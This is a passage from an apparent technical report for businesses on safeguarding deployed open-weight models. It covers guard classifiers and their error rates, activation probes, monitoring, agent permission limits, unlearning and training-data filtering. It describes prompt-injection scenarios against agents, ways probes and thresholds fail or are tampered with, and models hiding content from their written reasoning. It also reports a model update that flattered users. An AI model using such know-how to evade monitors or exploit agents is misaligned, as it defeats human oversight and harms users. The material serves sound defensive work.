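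An integrator can check the prompt, the answer or both. Blocking a prompt saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but checking the answer shows whether the model produced anything harmful. An input filter might block a novelist's alarming question even if the model would have given a harmless reply. Checking answers adds delay, since most guards need the complete text. Qwen3Guard also comes in a streaming version that avoids this delay. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety evaluation, explains that this version gives a new verdict after every token, based on all the text so far. The product can then cut off an answer midway, although the user will already have seen the beginning.

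When a guard flags something, the product can show a standard refusal, pass the case to a person or ask the model to try again. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) tested the last option with a guard that explains which rule an answer broke. When Ministral-8B, a small model, used these explanations to revise its answers on tasks with precise instructions, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Three other guards produced no improvement.

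### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a product receives 100,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. Its guard blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. That means it blocks 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

In general,

share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

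where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the guard catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. If 1% of requests were harmful, 31% of the same guard's alarms would be right. If half were harmful, as in many published tests, the figure would be 98%.

Published tests often report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right (precision, P) with the share of harm caught (recall, R):

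F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The guard in this example would have an F1 of 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only 8% in the product. An integrator therefore needs the two error rates separately and an estimate of the share of its own requests that are harmful.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic. In Reflection's test, Iris wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe requests at its default threshold, and four other specialised guards flagged between 4.8% and 29.3%. Reflection deliberately included borderline requests, so ordinary customers might trigger fewer false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues also compared the guards at thresholds where each flagged no more than 5% of safe items.

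| Guard | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, average of both modes | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 40.4% | 65.7% |

Reflection wrote the test and trained Iris on the same policy, which gives Iris an advantage. Qwen3Guard applies its own categories, so some of its apparent mistakes may be disagreements about what counts as harm. The gpt-oss-safeguard models do badly on answers partly because their confidence is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold far enough to meet the 5% limit therefore discards many correct alarms.

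A second check can remove many false alarms. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects such as biology, and a slower reasoning model then reviews them. If a second guard with the same error rates checked the 2,088 flagged requests in the example above, and the product blocked only those that both guards flagged, it would block 81 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones. Two-thirds of the blocks would then be correct. This assumes that the guards make unrelated mistakes. Both may well flag a harmless question that sounds dangerous, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

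### Fixed categories and the integrator's own rules

Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard learn their categories during training. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier has to infer its rules from thousands of labeled examples, without being given the policy behind the labels, so changing a rule means retraining it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives a written policy with each message, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. A games forum, for example, could give it a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise the wording whenever moderators disagreed with the results. Integrators can also start from the ready-made policies for this guard that OpenAI released in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

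Many rules a business cares about have little to do with the usual categories of harm. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered. A general safety filter would not flag a polite offer of a refund. A medical product has the opposite problem, because it needs to block sexual content without blocking questions about anatomy.

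To test such rules, Hoover and colleagues wrote 543 conversations, each with its own policy. Half of the policies had ten or more rules. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1%, even with an added category for policy violations, while DynaGuard-8B reached 73.1%. DynaGuard can also answer faster by skipping its written reasoning, which lowered its F1 only slightly, to 72.5%.

The difference between the two kinds of guard is less clear than these figures suggest. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same score for Llama Guard 3 on the same test, but 70.4% for the 4B version of Qwen3Guard, even though its categories are fixed. F1 can also make a weak guard look good. If half the conversations in a test break a rule, a guard that flags every conversation gets an F1 of 67%. Accuracy is more informative here, and *LPG* (2026) reports 71.8% for DynaGuard-4B, so it misjudged more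 than a quarter of the conversations.

*LPG* also warns that DynaGuard may depend on the exact wording and order of the policies it trained on. Hoover and colleagues used different rules for training and testing, so DynaGuard couldn't simply have memorised the answers. Still, a firm that writes its policies in another style should first test the guard on its own policies.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Special training also gives gpt-oss-safeguard only a modest advantage over the ordinary gpt-oss model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the 20b guard F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.9% on two public tests, compared with 78.7% and 75.9% for gpt-oss-20b. Before adding another model, a firm that already runs gpt-oss could therefore start by prompting it with a policy and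 using it as the classifier.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Guards can do very well on public test prompts and badly on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, classifying 85.3% of them correctly. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections but 33.8% on the 145 that Young created for the study. This drop of 57.2 percentage points is the paper's headline figure.

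The paper's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. The public set also had more harmless prompts (about 500, compared with ten in the new set), which guards usually get right, but this difference doesn't explain the drop.

One possible reason is that Qwen3Guard's training data included some of the public prompts or close copies of them, which Young suspects but can't prove. The new prompts may also have been harder, because many presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Some may not have been harmful at all. For example, one of Young's illustrations asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Many honest security staff ask that question, so a guard given only the question has no good reason to block it.

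Young argues that integrators should choose guards mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least on new prompts, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it also blocked 25.7% of harmless prompts. A guard that flags many prompts will score relatively well on a set where nearly all of them are harmful. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better choice. Its accuracy fell by 37.9 points, but it still classified 46.9% of the new prompts and 88.0% of harmless prompts correctly.

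Two guards also sometimes answered the harmful request instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. An integrator can keep these answers from reaching users by having its software accept only the expected labels and treat any other output from the guard as a failed check.

The new set is small, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, and Young tested only single English messages. The method, which is easy to copy, is therefore more useful to an integrator than the exact figures. An integrator would probably learn more from testing a few hundred fresh prompts about its own product, including harmless ones, than from any public ranking.

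### Prompts, reasoning and answers

Many open-weight models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a filter can check the reasoning as well as the prompt and the answer. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on all three kinds of text. They collected 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful, and had four models respond to them. Two of the models had had their refusals removed, so the responses included many harmful answers as well as refusals. For each kind of text, the table gives the average F1 of all 18 guards, followed by the error rates of the guard with the best balance.

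| Text | Average F1 | Best-balanced guard | Harmful text missed | Harmless text flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 75.8% | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning | 66.3% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answer | 70.5% | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |

About 92% of PolyGuard's alarms on prompts were right in this test. At the same error rates, in the product with 100 harmful requests a day, it would correctly block about 90 requests and wrongly block about 9,100, so only 1% of its alarms would be right. These false-alarm rates deserve some weight because the harmless prompts came from real conversations with a chatbot. The harmful prompts came from a published collection, so some guards may have benefited from the familiarity that Young describes. One of the 18 guards, Octopus, was trained on data from that collection.

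Reasoning is the hardest text to judge, probably in part because it may discuss a dangerous method even when it leads to a refusal. In one example, a model's reasoning described ways to hide a prohibited item from airport security, but its answer was a refusal. A filter that checks only the answer would correctly pass the refusal but miss the harmful reasoning. This is another reason to follow OpenAI's advice not to show users unfiltered reasoning.

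Disguised text is another weakness. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on answers fell from 86.1% to 35.2% when the test was limited to prompts that hid their meaning through encoding. A general-purpose assistant may have legitimate reasons to accept encoded text, but a bank's assistant could reject anything that isn't ordinary language before it reaches the guard.

Explanations from guards may also be less useful than they look. Wu and colleagues checked whether the explanations from four guards pointed to the words marked as making a text safe or unsafe, and the overlap never exceeded 15%. This is a harsh measure, because an explanation can be correct without repeating the original words, but staff who review blocked messages should read the message as well as the guard's explanation.

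### Other languages, specialist subjects and agents

All 18 guards in *TRACE* had higher F1 scores on Chinese reasoning than on English reasoning, and 17 did better in Chinese on prompts and answers. These results are weak evidence of how guards perform in languages with less training data. Alibaba states that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up about 94% of its training examples. For most of the others, the guard must rely heavily on what the underlying model had already learned.

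ServiceNow, a business-software company, tested its guard on English examples machine-translated into eight languages or regional varieties, including French, German and Japanese. According to *AprielGuard* (2025), performance stayed close to the English level, with a slight drop in Japanese. Translated tests are a reasonable start, but they can miss slang and local subjects, so an integrator should have native speakers write some of the test prompts.

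Specialist work is harder to filter. *SafePro* (2026) tested harmful instructions for AI agents doing professional jobs and concluded that existing guards lacked the necessary knowledge of those fields. Gpt-oss-safeguard, with a policy written for the test, beat Qwen3Guard by a large margin, but the larger general models that powered the agents judged the instructions much better than either. For a low-volume legal or engineering product, it may make sense to use the main model as the guard too.

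Agents also produce a different kind of text for guards to check, such as a long record of plans, tool calls and results in which the only sign of trouble is a payment to the wrong account. ServiceNow compared guards on public safety tests and on its own simulated agent records. The table shows how much harmful material each guard caught and how much harmless material it flagged.

| Guard | Harm caught, public tests | Harmless items flagged, public tests | Harm caught, agent records | Harmless items flagged, agent records |
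| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 94% | 18% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 87% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86% | 14% | 46% | 2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 86% | 13% | 86% | 83% |
| AprielGuard-8B | 89% | 11% | 77% | 2% |

Granite-Guardian's 86% on agent records is not meaningful because the model flagged nearly everything. AprielGuard did far better than the others, but ServiceNow had trained it on simulated agent records and also designed the test. AprielGuard caught 91% of attacks such as prompt injection in the same records, compared with 19% for gpt-oss-safeguard and 13% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

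Pham and colleagues found the same weakness on ATBench, a separate collection of agent records. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 7.3% and the two versions of Qwen3Guard stayed below 10%, while DynaGuard-4B reached 60.5%. The weakness seems fairly easy to reduce. The team rewrote each of 1,000 existing safety cases as several kinds of text, including conversations and agent records, and fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on them. Its F1 on ATBench rose from 9.8% to 66.4%, and its average on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points. The training records were synthetic, so performance on a firm's real agents could be lower.

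A guard's confidence also becomes unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. Every public guard that Pham and colleagues measured had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on at least one test. A guard might, for example, be 95% confident but right only 60% of the time. If a firm sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, many of the worst mistakes would never reach them. The team's training also penalised misplaced confidence, which reduced the gap to between 6 and 10 points.

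### When a filter is the better repair

A filter doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's skills as some weight repairs do. If a new rule blocks too many customers, the integrator can restore the old policy or threshold within minutes. If users find a new way to get harmful answers, staff can write a rule, try it on saved conversations and have it running the same day. Retraining the model would usually take longer and could introduce new faults.

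An integrator can also keep its filter when it replaces the model, but it should test the filter again because some guards' performance depends on the style of the text they classify. In *TRACE*, WildGuard had an F1 of 55.7% on reasoning from Qwen models and 66.8% on reasoning from Gemma models. The F1 of YuFeng-XGuard, the best guard for reasoning, varied by only about two points.

The main disadvantage is that a guard has to be fitted to the product. Someone has to write the policy, label a sample of real conversations, choose thresholds and keep checking the false alarms. Every check also adds running costs and some delay. *LPG* reports 258 milliseconds for DynaGuard-4B, which a person typing questions would hardly notice. An agent that takes 40 steps would lose about ten seconds if the guard checked each one.

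A filter also has no effect when someone runs the same model elsewhere, and the gains Concordia measured from DeepSeek's own guardrails have the same limit.

A filter and a repaired model may stop fewer attacks together than their separate scores suggest. Developers train both on many of the same public collections of harmful prompts, so an unusual request that gets past the filter may also get past the model's refusals. The integrator should therefore test the whole product and count the harmful answers that reach a user.

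## What can monitoring and limits on the system add?

A filter usually checks each message or conversation separately. Monitoring compares them over time, so it can reveal an attack spread across many harmless-looking steps, although often only after some harm has occurred. Limits on the system restrict what the model's output can do, and they still apply when the filter and the model's refusals have both failed.

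### Watching behaviour over time

The simplest pattern to monitor for is repeated forbidden requests from one account. Suppose each request has a 2% chance of getting past the filter and the model's refusals. A user who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the integrator suspends the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10% without any improvement to the filter. This works best where accounts are hard to get, as at a bank, because a suspended user can otherwise open another. A person should also read the messages before closing an account permanently, because a nurse who asks about drug doses all day may set off the same filter repeatedly.

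Unusual tool calls can reveal a prompt injection that the filter missed. If an agent that normally opens one customer's record per conversation opens forty, it may be following injected instructions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from cybersecurity agencies in five countries, recommends comparing agents with a baseline of normal behaviour and triggering an alert or a pause when they depart from it. It also describes how this can fail. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. An integrator should therefore log which user, document or tool result led to each action, and keep the logs where the agent can't change them.

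User reports can reveal harmful answers written in polite, ordinary language, such as wrong advice about a medicine, and faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier evaluations had missed but that appeared when staff used a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. An integrator can similarly turn each confirmed report into a test prompt. But users can't report mistakes they don't notice, and those who wanted a harmful answer won't report it.

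After changing the model or adapter, an integrator can compare the rates of refusals, filter alarms, tool calls and complaints with those from before the change. This can reveal that the model has started refusing harmless requests, which a safety filter would not flag. Each log entry needs to include the versions of the model, adapter, prompt and filter, or staff won't know which change caused a problem.

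This logging creates a privacy risk because logs can contain customers' messages, company records and access keys. The risk is a particular problem for firms that chose an open-weight model to keep their data private. A firm could delete full conversations after a few weeks, keep only counts and tool records for longer, and restrict access to both.

Review also takes staff time. The product with 100,000 requests a day in the earlier filter example would produce 2,088 alarms a day, and reading them at one minute each would take almost 35 hours. A firm with that many alarms would probably have to review only the accounts with several alarms and a random sample of the rest. It also needs someone on duty who can stop an agent, or software that pauses it automatically. Follow-up guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also mentions ways to interrupt or halt agents.

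### Classifiers that read the model's activations

An integrator that runs the weights itself can also monitor the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something in them, such as a harmful request. The simplest kind computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ, as before, gives a number between 0 and 1. If x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The probe raises an alarm if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds little work, whereas a guard model has to process the text again. A firm that rents its model from a host usually receives only text, so it would need the host to run the probe.

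Reflection, the company behind the Iris guard, built a probe to detect help with cyberattacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared the probe with Moonshot's Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text rather than activations. They chose thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
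| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful passages caught in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe was much better at finding harm within long sessions. For single requests, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did better than the probe when all four had to keep false alarms low. Kimi K3 worked from a written policy, while the probe had the advantage of more than a million labelled training passages, which is more data than most integrators could collect.

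Running the probe slowed the model's output only slightly. With 64 simultaneous users, output speed fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a graphics processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. Sharing also increased the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Fewer studies compare probes with guard models. In preliminary tests on Gemma-3-27B, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed Llama Guard 3. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini were about as accurate as large language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

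The Gemini team also combined the two methods, having the probe decide the clear cases and pass about 8% of cases to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) reports that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use such combinations. An integrator could use a probe followed by a guard model to check every step of an agent's work without paying for a guard call each time.

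Determined attackers remain a problem. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against the model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, even though the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

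Probes can also flag harmless prompts because they contain alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on 450 prompts and tested them on others that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these. Before using a probe, an integrator should check that it beats a classifier that only counts words.

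Building a basic probe is fairly easy. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes alongside a model, describes a probe for toxic comments that took about four minutes to build on a laptop from a sample of 2,000 comments. The model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, so the example is weak evidence of how accurate such a probe would be on a modern model.

### Keeping a probe accurate after tuning

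Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a probe trained on the original model may stop working. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on two instruct models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, measuring AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 0.8% to 3.3% after compression, depending on the compression method.

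The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal data, but in only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones.

Retraining the probe on the tuned model recovered most of the loss, but Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The integrator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a formula that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then reads the converted activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test by a lenient standard, which counted a case as repaired if it regained half the lost AUC or rose above 0.70.

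A probe can become unusable even if its AUC doesn't change. If tuning raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. AUC barely changed in any of the 18 tests, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 15,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000 for a product with 100,000 harmless requests a day.

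An integrator can correct the false-alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that only 1% of them reach. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine tests in the first phase of the study. An integrator should reset the threshold even after converting the activations, because one version of the conversion left the false-alarm rate far from its target every time.

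The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. In a set of 1,000, the ten highest scores determine a 1% threshold, so an insider can raise the threshold by adding ten harmful prompts with very high scores. After Shire and Kim did this, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A person or another model can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The reasoning may explain an odd tool call that would be hard to interpret from the log alone. But Alfano and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning can become a less reliable signal when training rewards a model for getting past the monitor. An integrator should therefore avoid training its model to produce reasoning that looks clean.

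Reasoning may also leave out more as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, in a UK AI Security Institute report titled *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. According to coverage of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

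GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, and the tests don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Suspicious reasoning is still worth investigating, but an integrator shouldn't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that an agent's actions are safe.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

In August 2026, Australian media reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't undo it. A message filter would probably have allowed a request to book a class. The booking system could have prevented both problems by enforcing the advance-booking limit and letting each user change only their own bookings.

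Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. The system has to check this access every time the agent acts. In one scenario from the five countries' agencies, a customer-support agent relies on permissions granted when it started. An attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can use account functions that should have required a new check, then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Isolation, which means running agents in separate environments with separate access, would make it harder for the attacker to reach those other agents.

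Spending and rate limits cap the damage from an agent that has already gone wrong. The agencies recommend human approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need it. If the agent makes that decision, it could be persuaded not to ask for approval.

Rollback applies to both the agent's actions and the model. Integrators of open-weight models can keep the old weights and return to them at any time, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw an old version. Integrators also need to keep the prompts, filters and probe thresholds that match the old weights.

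### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 400 refund requests a day, 60 of them for more than $50. The payment software enforces these rules, and the agent can't change them:

- The agent can see only the logged-in customer's orders. It can refund each order once, for no more than the price paid, and only to the original card.
- Staff must approve any refund above $50.
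- Without approval, the agent can refund at most $100 per customer each month and $10,000 in total each day.
- Every refund waits 24 hours before payment, so staff can cancel it.

An attacker who gains full control of the agent can approve at most $10,000 of automatic refunds a day. Staff who notice within 24 hours can cancel them all. If they take three days, the first two days' payments will have gone out, and the loss could reach $20,000. Attackers can also use up the daily cap on purpose, leaving honest customers waiting for approval.

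Reviewing 60 refunds a day at three minutes each takes three hours. Reviewing all 400 would take 20 hours, and staff under that pressure might approve requests without reading them. Staff also need to see the order and the customer's own words, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

| Harm | Limit | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sends money to a stranger's card | Refunds go only to the original card | Dishonest customers can still get refunds on their own orders |
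| The agent approves many small false claims | Customer and daily caps, 24-hour delay | Losses up to the caps until someone notices |
| The agent approves one large false claim | Staff approval | Staff can make mistakes or be misled |
| The agent reveals another customer's address | Access only to the logged-in customer's orders | An attacker with a stolen account can see that customer's data |
| The agent promises a refund against the shop's rules | The payment software blocks the payment | The shop may still owe the money, as Air Canada did |
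| The agent gives dangerous advice | None of these limits | The full harm |

The situation in the last row could arise in an ordinary conversation. A customer returning a box of sleeping tablets might mention having just taken most of them. The agent might explain that the shop doesn't refund opened boxes, or tell the customer not to worry. Neither answer uses a tool, so the limits on refunds have no effect, and staff who read the log the next day may be too late to help.

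The shop could add a check that immediately passes any mention of an overdose or self-harm to a person, but this works only if a classifier recognises the message and someone is available. A stricter option is to let the agent choose only from replies that staff have written about refunds. The agent could then no longer invent medical advice, but it would be much less useful to customers with unusual questions, and it could still send the reply about opened boxes.

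## Which faults are beyond an integrator's reach?

An integrator's repairs don't change the copies of a model that other people download. They rarely remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, and they can't target a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Other people's copies

A firm could build a chemistry tutor on gpt-oss-120b and get it to refuse every dangerous request. But anyone can still download the original model, so almost as many people may be able to get dangerous answers as before.

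The developer can't take the model back either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. With gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, OpenAI could only publish corrected weights and hope people switched. Nobody can reliably trace the old copies, because a watermark (a hidden signal that identifies a model) can become undetectable once someone compresses, tunes or merges the model.

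Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counts some 7,000 shared models that people have deliberately tuned to have no safeguards.

How much other copies of the model matter depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants dangerous text can get it from any copy, so one firm's repair is at most an inconvenience. Someone who wants to steal from an online shop through its refund agent has to attack that shop's agent, and can use an unfiltered copy only for practice. Ordinary users mostly stay with the product they already use. An integrator's repair can therefore protect its own customers and systems well, but it does little to prevent misuse that needs only the model.

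### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of what it learned from its training text in place, so the model may still contain the answer to a question it refuses. A method called unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights of a model that learned it and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

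I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, the weights should look the same whichever year was correct. A model that has merely learned to avoid the question fails this test, because the right year still affects its weights.

Nobody can directly compute whether unlearning has removed facts from a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger used an experiment. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. Because the facts were unrelated, retraining on the 628 couldn't teach the model the 157. If it could answer questions about those again, the information must still have been in its weights. For facts learned in the original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning, with every unlearning method they tried.

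That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still been hidden rather than removed. On a four-option test, a model that had forgotten everything would score about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of 53%, or about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

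One of the methods they tested, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), shows how this can happen. It trains the model to minimise

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(general text) − h₀(general text)‖²

where h is the model's activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is what they were before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are numbers that set the strength of each part. The first part replaces the model's internal picture of hazardous text with something meaningless. The second keeps everything else as it was. Nothing in this formula erases the weights that store the facts. It is enough to scramble the route to them, and later training can clear the route again.

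### Harmless tuning can bring the knowledge back

An integrator's own fine-tuning may reverse unlearning, even if nobody attacks the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU, an unlearning method, to three open-weight models and then fine-tuned them on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life-science material. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a four-option test of facts related to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

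| Model and subject | Original model | After unlearning | After ordinary tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 26.8% | 35.7% |

Tuning restored between 64% and 97% of the lost accuracy in biology, and between 37% and 67% in the cyber tests. Most integrators would tune on far less text. Five thousand examples of 500 tokens each come to 2.5 million tokens, a hundredth of the amount used here, so a small tuning job might restore less.

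Keeping hazardous subjects out of the tuning data may not stop a model from relearning what it was made to forget. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the form of the sentences can matter more than their subject. They made a Llama-2-7B model forget ten authors from a set of 200 invented ones. They then tuned it either on other facts about those ten or on questions about different authors that had the same form as the forgotten questions, such as "What is the full name of the author born in...?" The questions with the same form brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case, they brought names back after a few updates, while the facts about the forgotten authors brought back none.

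In a separate test on Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning on meaningless filler text restored about as much of the unlearned knowledge as fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter. Material was harder to recover when it had been reworded in many ways before unlearning. Most of this evidence comes from facts added to the model by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that such facts may respond to unlearning differently from those learned in the original training.

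Unlearning can still be useful inside one product. An integrator could tune the model first, unlearn last, and keep the resulting weights on its own servers, where no outsider can retrain them. It would have to repeat the unlearning after every new round of tuning. The result would still be more like training the model to refuse strongly than like removing the knowledge, so users could try to reach that knowledge by prompting. Deeb and Roger cite hand-written jailbreaks that succeeded against the unlearning method RMU.

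### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Keeping dangerous material out of the original training text is a sturdier approach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and for the others the team removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

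They used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 specialist papers and treated any document containing at least two of the terms as suspect. The strictest version of the filter dropped all suspect documents, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of them to a small classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

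The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of the specialist papers. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps. According to Casper and colleagues, safeguards added after training have withstood several hundred steps at best in independent tests. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, presumably because the models had learned little of it in the first place.

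This is a large improvement, but a determined group could probably still get past it. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at $3 per processor-hour, and a longer run would cost only a little more. Finding the right text to train on may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that making the WMDP test and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

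The main weakness of filtering hazardous text out of training data is that the model can still use such text when it appears in the prompt. One test used 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a scientific paper in hand. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, made them much worse at using the abstract. But no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

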